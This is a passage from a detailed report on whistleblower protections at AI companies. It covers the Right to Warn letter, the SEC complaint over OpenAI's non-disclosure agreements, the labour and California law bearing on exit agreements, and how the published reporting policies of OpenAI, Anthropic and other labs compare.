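Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, and Aschenbrenner's memo complained that OpenAI protected its secrets badly. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that well-designed protections can avoid exposing trade secrets. The second principle attempts this by letting an employee give a regulator or an expert body the full details without publishing them. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes how lawmakers designing such rules must choose which workers to protect, what those workers may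 disclose, and to whom.

Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information, however, depends on the information's value to competitors, not on how dangerous it is. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent might be worthless to a rival company and still do great harm if published. The rule against releasing information unnecessarily should exclude it, but this again leaves the decision to the employee.

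The letter does not define "risk-related" either. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. This definition excludes a quarrel with a manager but little else. It covers a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, and might cover one that puts translators out of work. Hilton wanted the term to be broad, and hoped that people worried about present-day harms would support the letter alongside those worried about catastrophe.

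A broad definition does little damage in the first principle, which would only free people to criticise. It is harder to defend in the fourth, where it could justify publishing a trade secret over a minor fault. Saunders conceded that the principles were not fully precise and that anyone implementing them would have to work out more details. An obvious one would be to require more serious harm for making confidential information public than for criticism.

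Employees may also be poor judges of risk. An engineer usually sees only part of a decision, and nobody elected her. Someone who believes, as Kokotajlo did, that AI will probably lead to catastrophe might consider almost any disclosure justified. Many whistleblower laws deal with this by protecting only people who reasonably believe what they report, but the letter has no such test.

The signatories' best reply is that nobody else in the company was accountable to the public either. An executive who decides to cut a test short also acts on partial information, and has money at stake in the release. An adequate channel would first give the decision to directors, regulators and outside experts instead of the executive or the employee. The employee's own judgement would matter only if those people failed to act. The reply is strong when such a channel exists but much weaker when it doesn't,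 because a published secret, unlike a mistaken warning, can't be taken back.

Still, LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* observes that the general idea of protecting whistleblowers later proved less controversial than one might have expected, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation.

### How little the signatories revealed

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, complained that people hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. He found surprisingly little in the letter about what safe development would look like, and nothing connecting the signatories' general fears to the companies' products and decisions. He acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain this, and thought employees should be able to talk about the risks they saw.

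This explanation is hard to test, because people would write a vague letter whether they knew something alarming but could not reveal it or knew nothing alarming at all. Nanda had said publicly that he had no particular warning to give. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that his clients still worried about legal liability if they spoke, despite OpenAI's promises in May.

Kokotajlo made one specific allegation. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review major new models before release. He told Roose that in late 2022 Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He said the board learned of the tests after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

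Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later retracted the denial, which Roose called very rare. He added that evidently not everyone at Microsoft had known, or wanted to say, that the company had bypassed the safety board and used OpenAI's model. Newton wrote his criticism before the retraction.

On Hard Fork, the New York Times podcast that Newton and Roose host, Kokotajlo struggled to give further examples and said his confidentiality agreement made it "tricky". He also argued that people did not need OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of AGI, because public information was enough. That seems to weaken the case for letting employees reveal confidential information, although public information could show only that powerful AI might be dangerous in general. Outsiders needed someone like Kokotajlo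 to tell them that Microsoft had tested a model in India without the safety board's approval.

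## The complaint to the SEC and whether the agreements were lawful

At about the time that the signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked companies for promises the law did not require, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers argued that the company's contracts had broken existing laws. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and followed it on 1 July 2024 with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, said the complaint asked for a federal investigation of both the agreements and any misconduct they had discouraged employees from disclosing.

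The complaint stayed confidential, but The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, whistleblowers had given a copy of the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, which shared it with the Associated Press.

### What the whistleblowers alleged

The law firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

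1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about violations of securities law.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves violated securities law.
4. Employees had to give up compensation that Congress had created to encourage people to report.

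In *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, Nicodemus reported a fifth allegation, that employees had to notify OpenAI when they communicated with regulators.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, and to make the company tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC. They also asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and order it to correct its "culture of secrecy". Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) adds that they wanted the SEC to review the changes OpenAI was already making.

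Kohn called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law that created the SEC's whistleblower programme. He also said they might have violated federal law on obstruction of justice, but that charge looks weaker. The statute he cited in the letter punishes people who retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. OpenAI's known threats were against people who would not sign its exit papers, and nobody has shown that it punished someone for going to the authorities.

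### Rule 21F-17(a) and private companies

The complaint rested mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), under which "no person may take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client.

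The rule applies to any "person", so it can cover a company whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Private companies also sell securities, and they can defraud the people who buy them.

The SEC had already applied the rule to a private company. In September 2023 it announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a Nebraska energy and technology company that had made some departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards (SEC, 2023). Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The rule also covers threats to enforce an agreement, so OpenAI could not have defended itself just by showing that it had never carried out its threats.

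Other penalties have varied widely. The engineering contractor KBR paid $130,000 in the first case under the rule, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. Kohn told Gensler that KBR had to pay even though it had drafted its wording before Congress passed Dodd-Frank and had agreed to correct it. He concluded that OpenAI's reforms in May 2024 should not spare it a penalty. He also cited the $18 million that J.P. Morgan Securities paid in January 2024 as a penalty over agreements with its clients.

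A fine the size of Monolith's would have been negligible for a company valued by investors at $86 billion. A notice to former employees might have mattered more. Monolith told people who had signed its agreements that they could still collect awards for reporting to government agencies, and the SEC took this into account when it set the fine. OpenAI's May 2024 notice instead covered vested units, criticism and solicitation.

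### Grassley's questions and OpenAI's response

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had campaigned for more than a decade against agreements that stop employees from reporting to the government. His staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked three questions and set a deadline of 15 August:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
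- How many employees had asked since the start of 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, what did they want to disclose, and did OpenAI let them?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced in that time, and how did each one end?

The second question concerned the complaint's central allegation. A single refusal would have been strong evidence that OpenAI had impeded a report. An answer of "none" would have been harder to interpret, since employees might have had nothing to report, been afraid to ask, or gone to the authorities without asking.

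OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency, Press Herald reported. Her reply clarified current employees' rights but didn't settle whether the earlier contracts were lawful. A spokesperson for Grassley said OpenAI had not yet supplied the documents his staff requested in July.

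Bourgeois overstated the change in claiming that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for "all" current and former employees. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that Kwon had kept the exception for mutual agreements in his letter to the five senators the day before.

As of December 2026, the complaint has no publicly known outcome, and neither side seems to have published full answers to Grassley's questions. The SEC generally investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it, so its silence could mean that it rejected the complaint, investigated and found too little, or never opened a case.

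### Whether the exceptions in the release answer the complaint

OpenAI's best defence was that paragraph 5 of its exit contract, the leaked General Release, let employees report to government agencies. The table compares each allegation with the contract's wording.

| Allegation | Wording of the leaked release | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on criticism has no exception for the SEC | Paragraph 14 has none, but paragraph 5 allows reports to agencies | Weak |
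| Employees need consent to inform federal authorities | Paragraph 12 requires consent for any disclosure; paragraph 5 probably overrides it | Partial |
| Employees must keep the agreement secret | Paragraph 10 allows disclosures the law requires; paragraph 5 probably allows a voluntary report to an agency | Partial |
| Employees give up whistleblower compensation | Paragraphs 5 and 20 waive money connected with agency cases | Strongest |
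| Employees must notify OpenAI about contact with regulators | Paragraph 14 requires notice of orders from a court or agency, not of voluntary reports | Partial |

The dispute also covered documents other than the release. Kohn's letter referred to contracts that employees had to sign to get a job or severance pay, and he attached several agreements to the complaint. Some of them may have had no exception for disclosures to government agencies.

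Paragraph 5 also has gaps. Read literally, it protects someone who gives information for a "claim, hearing or investigation" before an agency, but it is less clear whether it covers a first tip, sent before any investigation exists. A sentence in paragraph 20 refers more broadly to "communicating with any government agencies", but it limits only the duty to arbitrate.

A bigger problem is the confidentiality agreement that employees signed when they joined. The release left it "unaffected", so paragraph 5 could not add an exception to it. If the confidentiality agreement required consent before an employee could give the SEC an internal document, that requirement still applied.

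The fourth allegation concerns the waiver of whistleblower awards. The SEC pays eligible whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with more than $1 million in penalties. An employee whose report led to a $20 million penalty could receive $2 million to $6 million, which might make up for a ruined career. Someone who has waived the award is still free to report but has much less reason to take the risk.

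Monolith's contract had a similar structure. *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes passages that let former employees file charges with any agency and take part in the agency's case, but made them give up any money they might recover. The SEC still found a violation, so a company can't make a waiver of awards lawful by adding a sentence that permits reports.

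OpenAI could still have argued that its waiver was narrower. Paragraph 5 covers money from claims that an agency pursues "on Employee's behalf", and paragraph 20 covers recovery "from OpenAI". Strictly speaking, an SEC award is neither, because the agency pays it out of its own fund. That argument is reasonable, but an employee with seven days to sign would have read that she was giving up "any monetary or other recovery", and could easily have concluded that she would get nothing for going to the SEC. Since the rule forbids any action that impedes a report, this wording was probably OpenAI's greatest legal risk.

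### Whether keeping vested equity was valid consideration

Rule 21F-17(a) protects reports to the SEC, but it would not protect a former employee who criticised OpenAI in a newspaper. She would need to argue that the non-disparagement clause never bound her, and the most obvious argument is that OpenAI gave her nothing in return for it.

In return for signing, the departing employee kept only units that had already vested. As a rule, someone who promises only what they already owe has not given consideration. If an employer owes a worker $5,000 in salary and says it will pay only if she promises never to criticise it, her promise generally doesn't bind her.

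OpenAI would have replied that it owed her the units only if she delivered a release, because section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement otherwise cancelled them. By accepting her release, OpenAI gave up the cancellation, and that was worth a great deal to her. Courts usually ask whether each side gave something, and seldom whether the exchange was fair.

This argument works for the release of legal claims, but less well for the ban on criticism. If section 7.5(c) entitled OpenAI only to an ordinary release of claims, an employee who offered one had done all she needed to keep her units, and OpenAI gave her nothing more for her silence. If the words "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" let OpenAI insist on the ban, then she kept her units in exchange for both the release and her silence. The argument about consideration depends on the same ambiguous phrase as the argument about what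 OpenAI could demand.

Someone who left with no vested units had a stronger case. For example, an engineer who resigned after eleven months under a one-year cliff, and signed because HR sent her the form, received no equity or severance in return. OpenAI would have had to point to smaller promises, such as its agreement to arbitrate its own disputes.

A signer with vested units could also have argued duress, since OpenAI had threatened most of her wealth and given her a week to decide. But she would have had to explain why she declared in paragraph 9 that she was signing voluntarily, and OpenAI would have said it was only applying a condition she accepted when she joined.

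Other terms gave her less reason to challenge the agreement. Under paragraph 18, if one clause proved unenforceable the rest would survive, so OpenAI risked little by including a ban that might fail. Courts often resolve ambiguities against whoever drafted a contract, but paragraph 22 ruled out interpreting this one strictly against either side. If she lost, she would generally have had to pay OpenAI's legal fees. An arbitrator would have heard the case in private, so other former employees might not have learned of it even if she won. No public ruling on the question is known.

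### The labour board's McLaren Macomb decision

In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together, ruled on severance agreements at a Michigan hospital, McLaren Macomb. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* explains that the board held it unlawful to offer an agreement with a broad non-disparagement or confidentiality clause that makes employees give up rights such as discussing working conditions. The hospital's confidentiality clause let former employees reveal the terms only to a spouse and professional advisers, or when legally compelled, and paragraph 10 of OpenAI's release closely resembles it. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) notes that the decision was aimed at provisions not "narrowly tailored".

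An employer violates the rule by offering such an agreement, even if the employee refuses to sign, so Kokotajlo's refusal would not have protected OpenAI. The company did have one defence that many employers lack, because paragraphs 10 and 14 exempt rights under the National Labor Relations Act "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived". But an employee would need to know labour law to understand what that exemption allowed. In a later case, Valley Radiology, the NLRB judge said the test was whether an employer's statements have "a reasonable tendency" to interfere with employees' rights. An exemption that few readers understand might not remove that tendency.

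The decision has two large gaps for AI employees. It doesn't protect supervisors, because the underlying rights belong to "non-supervisory employees" (Thompson Coburn, 2026), so it would almost certainly have excluded team leaders such as Sutskever and Leike. It also concerns pay and working conditions. An engineer could complain publicly about 80-hour weeks before a launch, but a warning that the model might help someone make a biological weapon has little to do with her own working conditions.

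A case from April 2026 illustrates the second gap. The Korean Resource Center in Los Angeles fired an employee who had emailed an outside organisation to complain that a planned mural was racially and culturally offensive. The NLRB (2026) dismissed the allegation that the firing was unlawful, because the email was not for the "mutual aid and protection" of employees. Someone who warned the public about an AI system would face the same objection.

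Time limits are a further obstacle, because the law normally gives people six months to file a charge. Someone who received OpenAI's old papers on 29 April 2024 would have had until about the end of October to complain about being offered them, and most people who had left earlier were already too late.

McLaren Macomb may be overruled. Fredrikson reported that when the hospital appealed, the federal court ruled against it on other grounds and declined to decide whether the board had interpreted the law correctly. In April 2026 the board unanimously applied the decision again in a case against Prime Communications, though its two Republican members said they were open to reconsidering it. By custom, the board needs three votes to overturn a precedent. Brightmine (2026) reported that a third Republican, James Macy, joined the board on 17 August. Nine days later the board's general counsel,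 Crystal Carey, said in a memo that she had asked the board to overrule McLaren Macomb in Valley Radiology.

In September, the new majority overturned its first precedent, which concerned discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. McLaren Macomb was still in force in late October, but employers had good reason to expect the board to overturn it.

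Overturning the newer test would not necessarily have made OpenAI's contract lawful. The judge who first heard the hospital's case had found its agreements lawful under the older test. The Sixth Circuit quoted the judge's reasons in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*: the agreements were voluntary, went only to people who had already left their jobs, and "did not impact their previously accrued benefits". OpenAI's agreement would have failed the last of these conditions because it put vested equity at risk.

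### California's rules on exit agreements

OpenAI chose California law to govern the release, and California restricts exit agreements more directly than federal law does. Since 2022, section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code has barred employers from using a separation agreement to stop people disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The protection can cover an interview with a newspaper as well as a report to an agency.

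If a non-disparagement clause restricts what an employee may disclose about workplace conditions, the employer must include a sentence telling her that she can still discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. Paragraph 14 of OpenAI's release has no such sentence. The only similar exception, in paragraph 10, covers sexual harassment and abuse. On its face, the release therefore seems to have broken the statute, which makes a non-complying provision unenforceable. OpenAI might have argued that its general exception for "protected rights" was enough, but the statute requires a specific sentence so that employees don't have to work out their rights themselves.

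The statute also requires employers to tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer, and to give them a reasonable time of at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's release said the employee had "been advised to consult with legal counsel", and its seven-day deadline normally contained five business days, so the company could claim to have met the minimum. A week may still not have been a reasonable time, given how complicated the equity was and that OpenAI refused people who asked for longer.

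Under the same section, employers may still ask for a general release of claims and protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. A separate whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to stop employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government, but it does not give employees a general right to go to the press.

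### Lawful but dangerous conduct

The three sets of rules protect different kinds of speech:

| Law | Subject | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff |
| Federal labour law, as applied in McLaren Macomb | Pay and working conditions of non-supervisory employees | Colleagues, unions and sometimes the public |
| California Government Code section 12964.5 | Workplace conduct the employee reasonably believes is unlawful | Anyone |

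Suppose an engineer who signed OpenAI's old release believes the company cut a safety test from four weeks to one. If OpenAI told investors it had run the full test, she can report this to the SEC, and California law probably lets her describe the suspected fraud in public too. If managers made her team work through the night to finish, she can probably complain about the hours.

If the company told nobody how long the test would take and no law required it to test, none of these rules would let her tell a newspaper that the model is dangerous. She would have to rely on OpenAI's May 2024 promise not to enforce the ban on criticism, or persuade an arbitrator that the ban had never been binding. Even then she could use only public information, because the confidentiality agreement she signed in return for her job would still cover the length of the test.

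## What AI companies changed in their own policies, 2024 to 2026

An employee who wants to warn about something dangerous but legal depends mostly on her employer's promises. In October 2024, OpenAI published its rules for staff who raise concerns. Anthropic published narrower rules in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI kept most of theirs private.

### OpenAI's first Raising Concerns Policy

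In April 2024, the month before its exit terms became public, OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, which lets employees report concerns anonymously at any hour, according to OpenAI (2026). Six months later it published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy. In it, OpenAI (2024) invited officers, employees and "extended workers" to take concerns to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The company promised not to retaliate against anyone who reported in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded, and forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously.

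OpenAI's response to a report depended on how it classified the concern. It investigated alleged violations of law or company policy, and sent some kinds directly to the board's audit committee. But it referred concerns about "business or policy decisions", including research plans and product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. The policy's examples of AI safety concerns were all violations of a law, a regulation or a company policy.

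Suppose an engineer had learned that OpenAI had cut a safety test from four weeks to one. If company policy required four weeks, she could have reported a violation and expected an investigation. If no policy set the length of the test, OpenAI would probably have treated her report as a launch concern and sent it to the people running the launch, who might have cut the test themselves. The Right to Warn letter had criticised whistleblower law for the same gap, because the law focused on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

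OpenAI published the policy after months of bad publicity, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* wondered how much of it was public relations.

### The expanded policy of January 2026

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. The main change was a separate category for AI safety concerns, which OpenAI (2026) defined as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The examples include gaps in testing or launch processes, weak safeguards and risks from a model's new capabilities, so the engineer's report would clearly qualify. The definition is almost as broad as the one William Saunders gave for the letter's "risk-related concerns".

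The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. In late 2025, OpenAI had also named only current employees and contractors when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked whom its policy protected from retaliation. OpenAI can still retaliate against former employees by excluding them from a share sale, as it once threatened to do.

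OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor". Staff who are uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance consults experts on the subject and can then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

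Compliance checks whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, not whether the model is safe, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. In the engineer's case, Compliance might find that the executives who shortened the test understood the risk and had authority to accept it. It could then close the matter, even if her complaint was that well-informed executives had made a bad decision. OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about safety in good faith. That is true, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule biologists about a biological risk. The board committee would be better placed, but the policy gives staff no direct route to it.

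OpenAI formally investigates misconduct, which includes *intentional* violations of its AI policies, but it lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework for testing models as a safety concern. A team that broke the framework by accident might therefore face only the lighter review for safety concerns.

The deadlines for misconduct reports and safety concerns also differ. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person when the review is over, which could be after the model's release.

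OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. It can send the reporter questions there without learning her name. The line's website is outside OpenAI's domain, which makes the claim more credible, but employees can't easily verify it. The main text of the new policy omits the earlier rule against trying to identify anonymous reporters.

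Under OpenAI's new policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority". They don't have to tell OpenAI first, which addresses one of the complaints whistleblowers made to the SEC about the company's earlier contracts. The 2024 version also allowed reports to government agencies, but the new one adds Congress and a link to the California attorney general's hotline.

Newspapers, academics and private safety organisations are not outside authorities. OpenAI asks staff to report misconduct by colleagues, and its list of misconduct includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks". If the engineer told a newspaper about the shortened test, a colleague could report her under the same policy.

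The appendix for the European Union offers more protection, because EU law requires it. The law may protect someone who goes public if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, that an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone would destroy the evidence. These conditions resemble the letter's fourth principle, on going public when other processes fail, but add an exception for emergencies that the letter lacked. An engineer in Ireland might therefore be protected for giving an interview that could get her colleague in San Francisco fired.

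### The gaps that AIWI found

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which more than 35 signatories joined. AIWI argued that outsiders can't judge a reporting system they can't read about. It also reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with the help of whistleblowing lawyers and scholars, and sent the company its findings. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy.

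AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists seven gaps in the 2024 version that would probably deter well-informed staff from using it to raise safety concerns. The table shows these gaps alongside AIWI's preliminary judgement of the new version.

| Gap in the 2024 policy | AIWI's judgement in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| The legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, controlled the process | Partly addressed: Compliance now coordinates it, but its independence from Legal, HR and executives is unclear |
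| No independent oversight | Open |
| No monitoring of the system or public figures on how it performs | Open |
| No commitment to keep the reporter informed | Addressed through the new deadlines |
| Unclear whether staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation | Open |
| Confusion about which concerns led to an investigation | Partly addressed through the new safety category |
| No stated rules on who could learn a reporter's identity | Open outside the EU |

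AIWI counted 8 of its 13 recommendations as significantly or partially addressed, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI was probably too generous about the deadlines, since OpenAI set them out only for misconduct. It also noted that OpenAI's policy has no appeal process and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders.

AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. But it had warned that gaps in OpenAI's policy did not mean OpenAI's system was weaker than its competitors', because those companies had published nothing comparable.

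Whether employees can enforce these policies may matter most. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. AIWI explains that a company policy generally creates no enforceable rights unless it states that it does and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. If OpenAI dismissed an engineer for raising concerns about a lawful but dangerous decision, she could show that the company had broken its own policy and still have no legal claim.

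Reporting internally can also be riskier than going straight to a regulator. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95 percent of the people in retaliation cases documented by the SEC had first reported inside their company. That figure is high partly because most whistleblowers start there, including about 75 percent of those in successful SEC cases in 2021. If both figures applied to the same 100 whistleblowers, and 20 of them suffered retaliation, it would have affected 19 of the 75 who started internally (about 25 percent) and 1 of the other 25 (4 percent). The real difference may be smaller or larger, because successful cases are not typical. But some difference is likely, since a company can't easily punish someone for reporting it if it doesn't know they did.

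### Anthropic's secret severance terms

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, had also used non-disparagement agreements. In summer 2024, after LessWrong users raised the matter, co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the company's position on the site. Another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed that the statement was official.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but that it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had recognised that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that it would not enforce existing agreements against people who raised concerns about safety.

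Anthropic's non-disparagement terms were much milder than OpenAI's, because someone who refused them lost only severance pay. But Anthropic started removing them two weeks after Piper's first article about OpenAI and told the public only later. One commenter asked why the company had waited for another user to "connect the dots" and put pressure on it.

McCandlish had written that people were free to say they had signed non-disparagement agreements, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements "were unclear on this point". A user called habryka replied that this seemed to be "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention the non-disparagement clause. In a follow-up in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He said everyone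 could now talk about having signed one, but Anthropic would continue to honour its obligations under mutual agreements.

Neel Nanda, the former Anthropic employee who had signed the Right to Warn letter, wrote that Anthropic had released him from his entire "concealed non-disparagement", rather than only making an exception for safety. So at least one former employee had promised both not to criticise Anthropic and not to reveal the promise.

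The secret agreement apparently still bound Nanda in June, when he wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that his statement was untrue, but readers could not have known that the agreement might have barred him from saying otherwise. OpenAI's secrecy clause had misled outsiders in the same way.

### Anthropic's policy on safety commitments

In November 2025 Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy, though it expected to share more "in the near future", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025). In December Anthropic published rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published.

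AIWI explains that Anthropic staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer's conduct go to the president. This process is simpler than OpenAI's and sends reports to someone with authority over safety. But both recipients are senior executives, which is a weakness if an employee thinks the leadership as a whole has made a bad decision.

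The reporting policy's scope also depends on what the RSP requires at the time. For example, if the RSP required a four-week test, an engineer could report a manager who stopped it after one week, but she would have no breach to report if Anthropic had already shortened the requirement to one week, even if she thought that change was dangerous. Anthropic's RSP page, updated on 2 December 2026, still links to the reporting policy and lists three new versions of the RSP that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

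AIWI praised Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. It also credited the company with acting without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, although California had already passed a law requiring large AI developers to have an internal reporting channel.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and pointed to Google's code of conduct. The institute did not accept that claim. The code lists where staff can take concerns and forbids retaliation, but the more detailed policies are internal.

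By its own account, Google DeepMind has some of the strongest rules of any company that answered. They cover breaches of law, pressure to lower safety standards, and misleading statements about what AI systems can do. It also appears to have reported the most complete deadlines: an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to take the concern outside the company if it misses them. OpenAI, which was still using its 2024 policy, and xAI said they had no deadlines.

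Outsiders can't check these answers against the internal documents, and some evidence casts doubt on them. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three. The evaluation assessed Google in general, not its AI laboratory specifically.

xAI described much weaker rules. Its policy covered only violations of law, and it offered anonymous reporting without specific technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. It protected people who went to a competent regulator, but not those who went to anyone else outside the company. An xAI engineer worried about a lawful but dangerous launch would have had no channel meant for her concern.

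Meta did not answer the survey. Its code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which the institute could not find publicly, and links to its own Integrity Line. In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies. The institute had also found no public policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though Alibaba promises in its code of ethics not to retaliate.

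The survey answers should be read with some caution. All four companies that completed this part chose the strongest option on independence, saying their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. One of the four was xAI, whose other answers were weak. Another was OpenAI, but AIWI could not tell from the company's policy how independent the process was.

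The answers to a question about outside disclosure are even harder to interpret. The institute asked whether companies protected staff who went to "regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups" when internal channels failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all answered "Full". But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, so its "full" protection doesn't extend to journalists. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have understood the question the same way.

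### The companies against the letter's four principles

No company is known to meet any of the letter's four principles in full. In the table, "partly met" means a company's published terms or survey answers satisfy some of the principle, and "unknown" means they don't show whether the company meets its main requirement. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic rely mostly on their published policies and statements, and those for Google DeepMind and xAI rely mostly on the late-2025 survey.

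| Company | 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | 2. Verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts | 3. Open criticism, except for trade secrets | 4. No retaliation for going public when other processes fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly met: dropped its standard clause but kept mutual agreements | Partly met: has an anonymous line, but Compliance decides what reaches the board and no independent body receives reports | Partly met: invites criticism inside the company and allows reports to authorities, but not disclosure to the public | Not met, except where EU law requires it |
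| Anthropic | Partly met: began removing its standard terms in June 2024 but still honours mutual agreements | Partly met: uses an outside tool, but reports go to an executive and cover only the RSP | Unknown: claims to protect outside disclosure, without a published rule on confidential facts | Unknown: claims to protect outside disclosure, without saying whether this includes the press |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown: some clauses appear to limit public disclosure, but it is unclear whether they ban criticism | Partly met: reports having a protected anonymous channel, under unpublished rules | Partly met: appears to leave reports to regulators unrestricted but to limit public disclosure | Unknown: appears to allow escalation to "external parties", without saying whether this includes the press |
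| xAI | Unknown: no published terms | Not met: no specific technical protection, and neither the board nor an independent body receives reports | Not met: covers only breaches of law | Not met: protects only reports to a regulator |
| Meta | Unknown: no published terms | Unknown: has an Integrity Line, but its policy is not public | Unknown | Unknown |

In its survey answer, OpenAI told the institute that it had no non-disparagement clauses "except in specific cases" where someone had entered a mutual agreement. The exception from May 2024 was therefore still in force in late 2025, which the company's 2024 statements had left uncertain.

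Anthropic appears to have said that none of its agreements contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing risks. That is hard to take literally if its staff sign ordinary confidentiality agreements, as people at AI companies generally do. The company may have meant only that it would not use those agreements against someone who raised a safety concern.

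### Trade secrets, national security and outside evaluators

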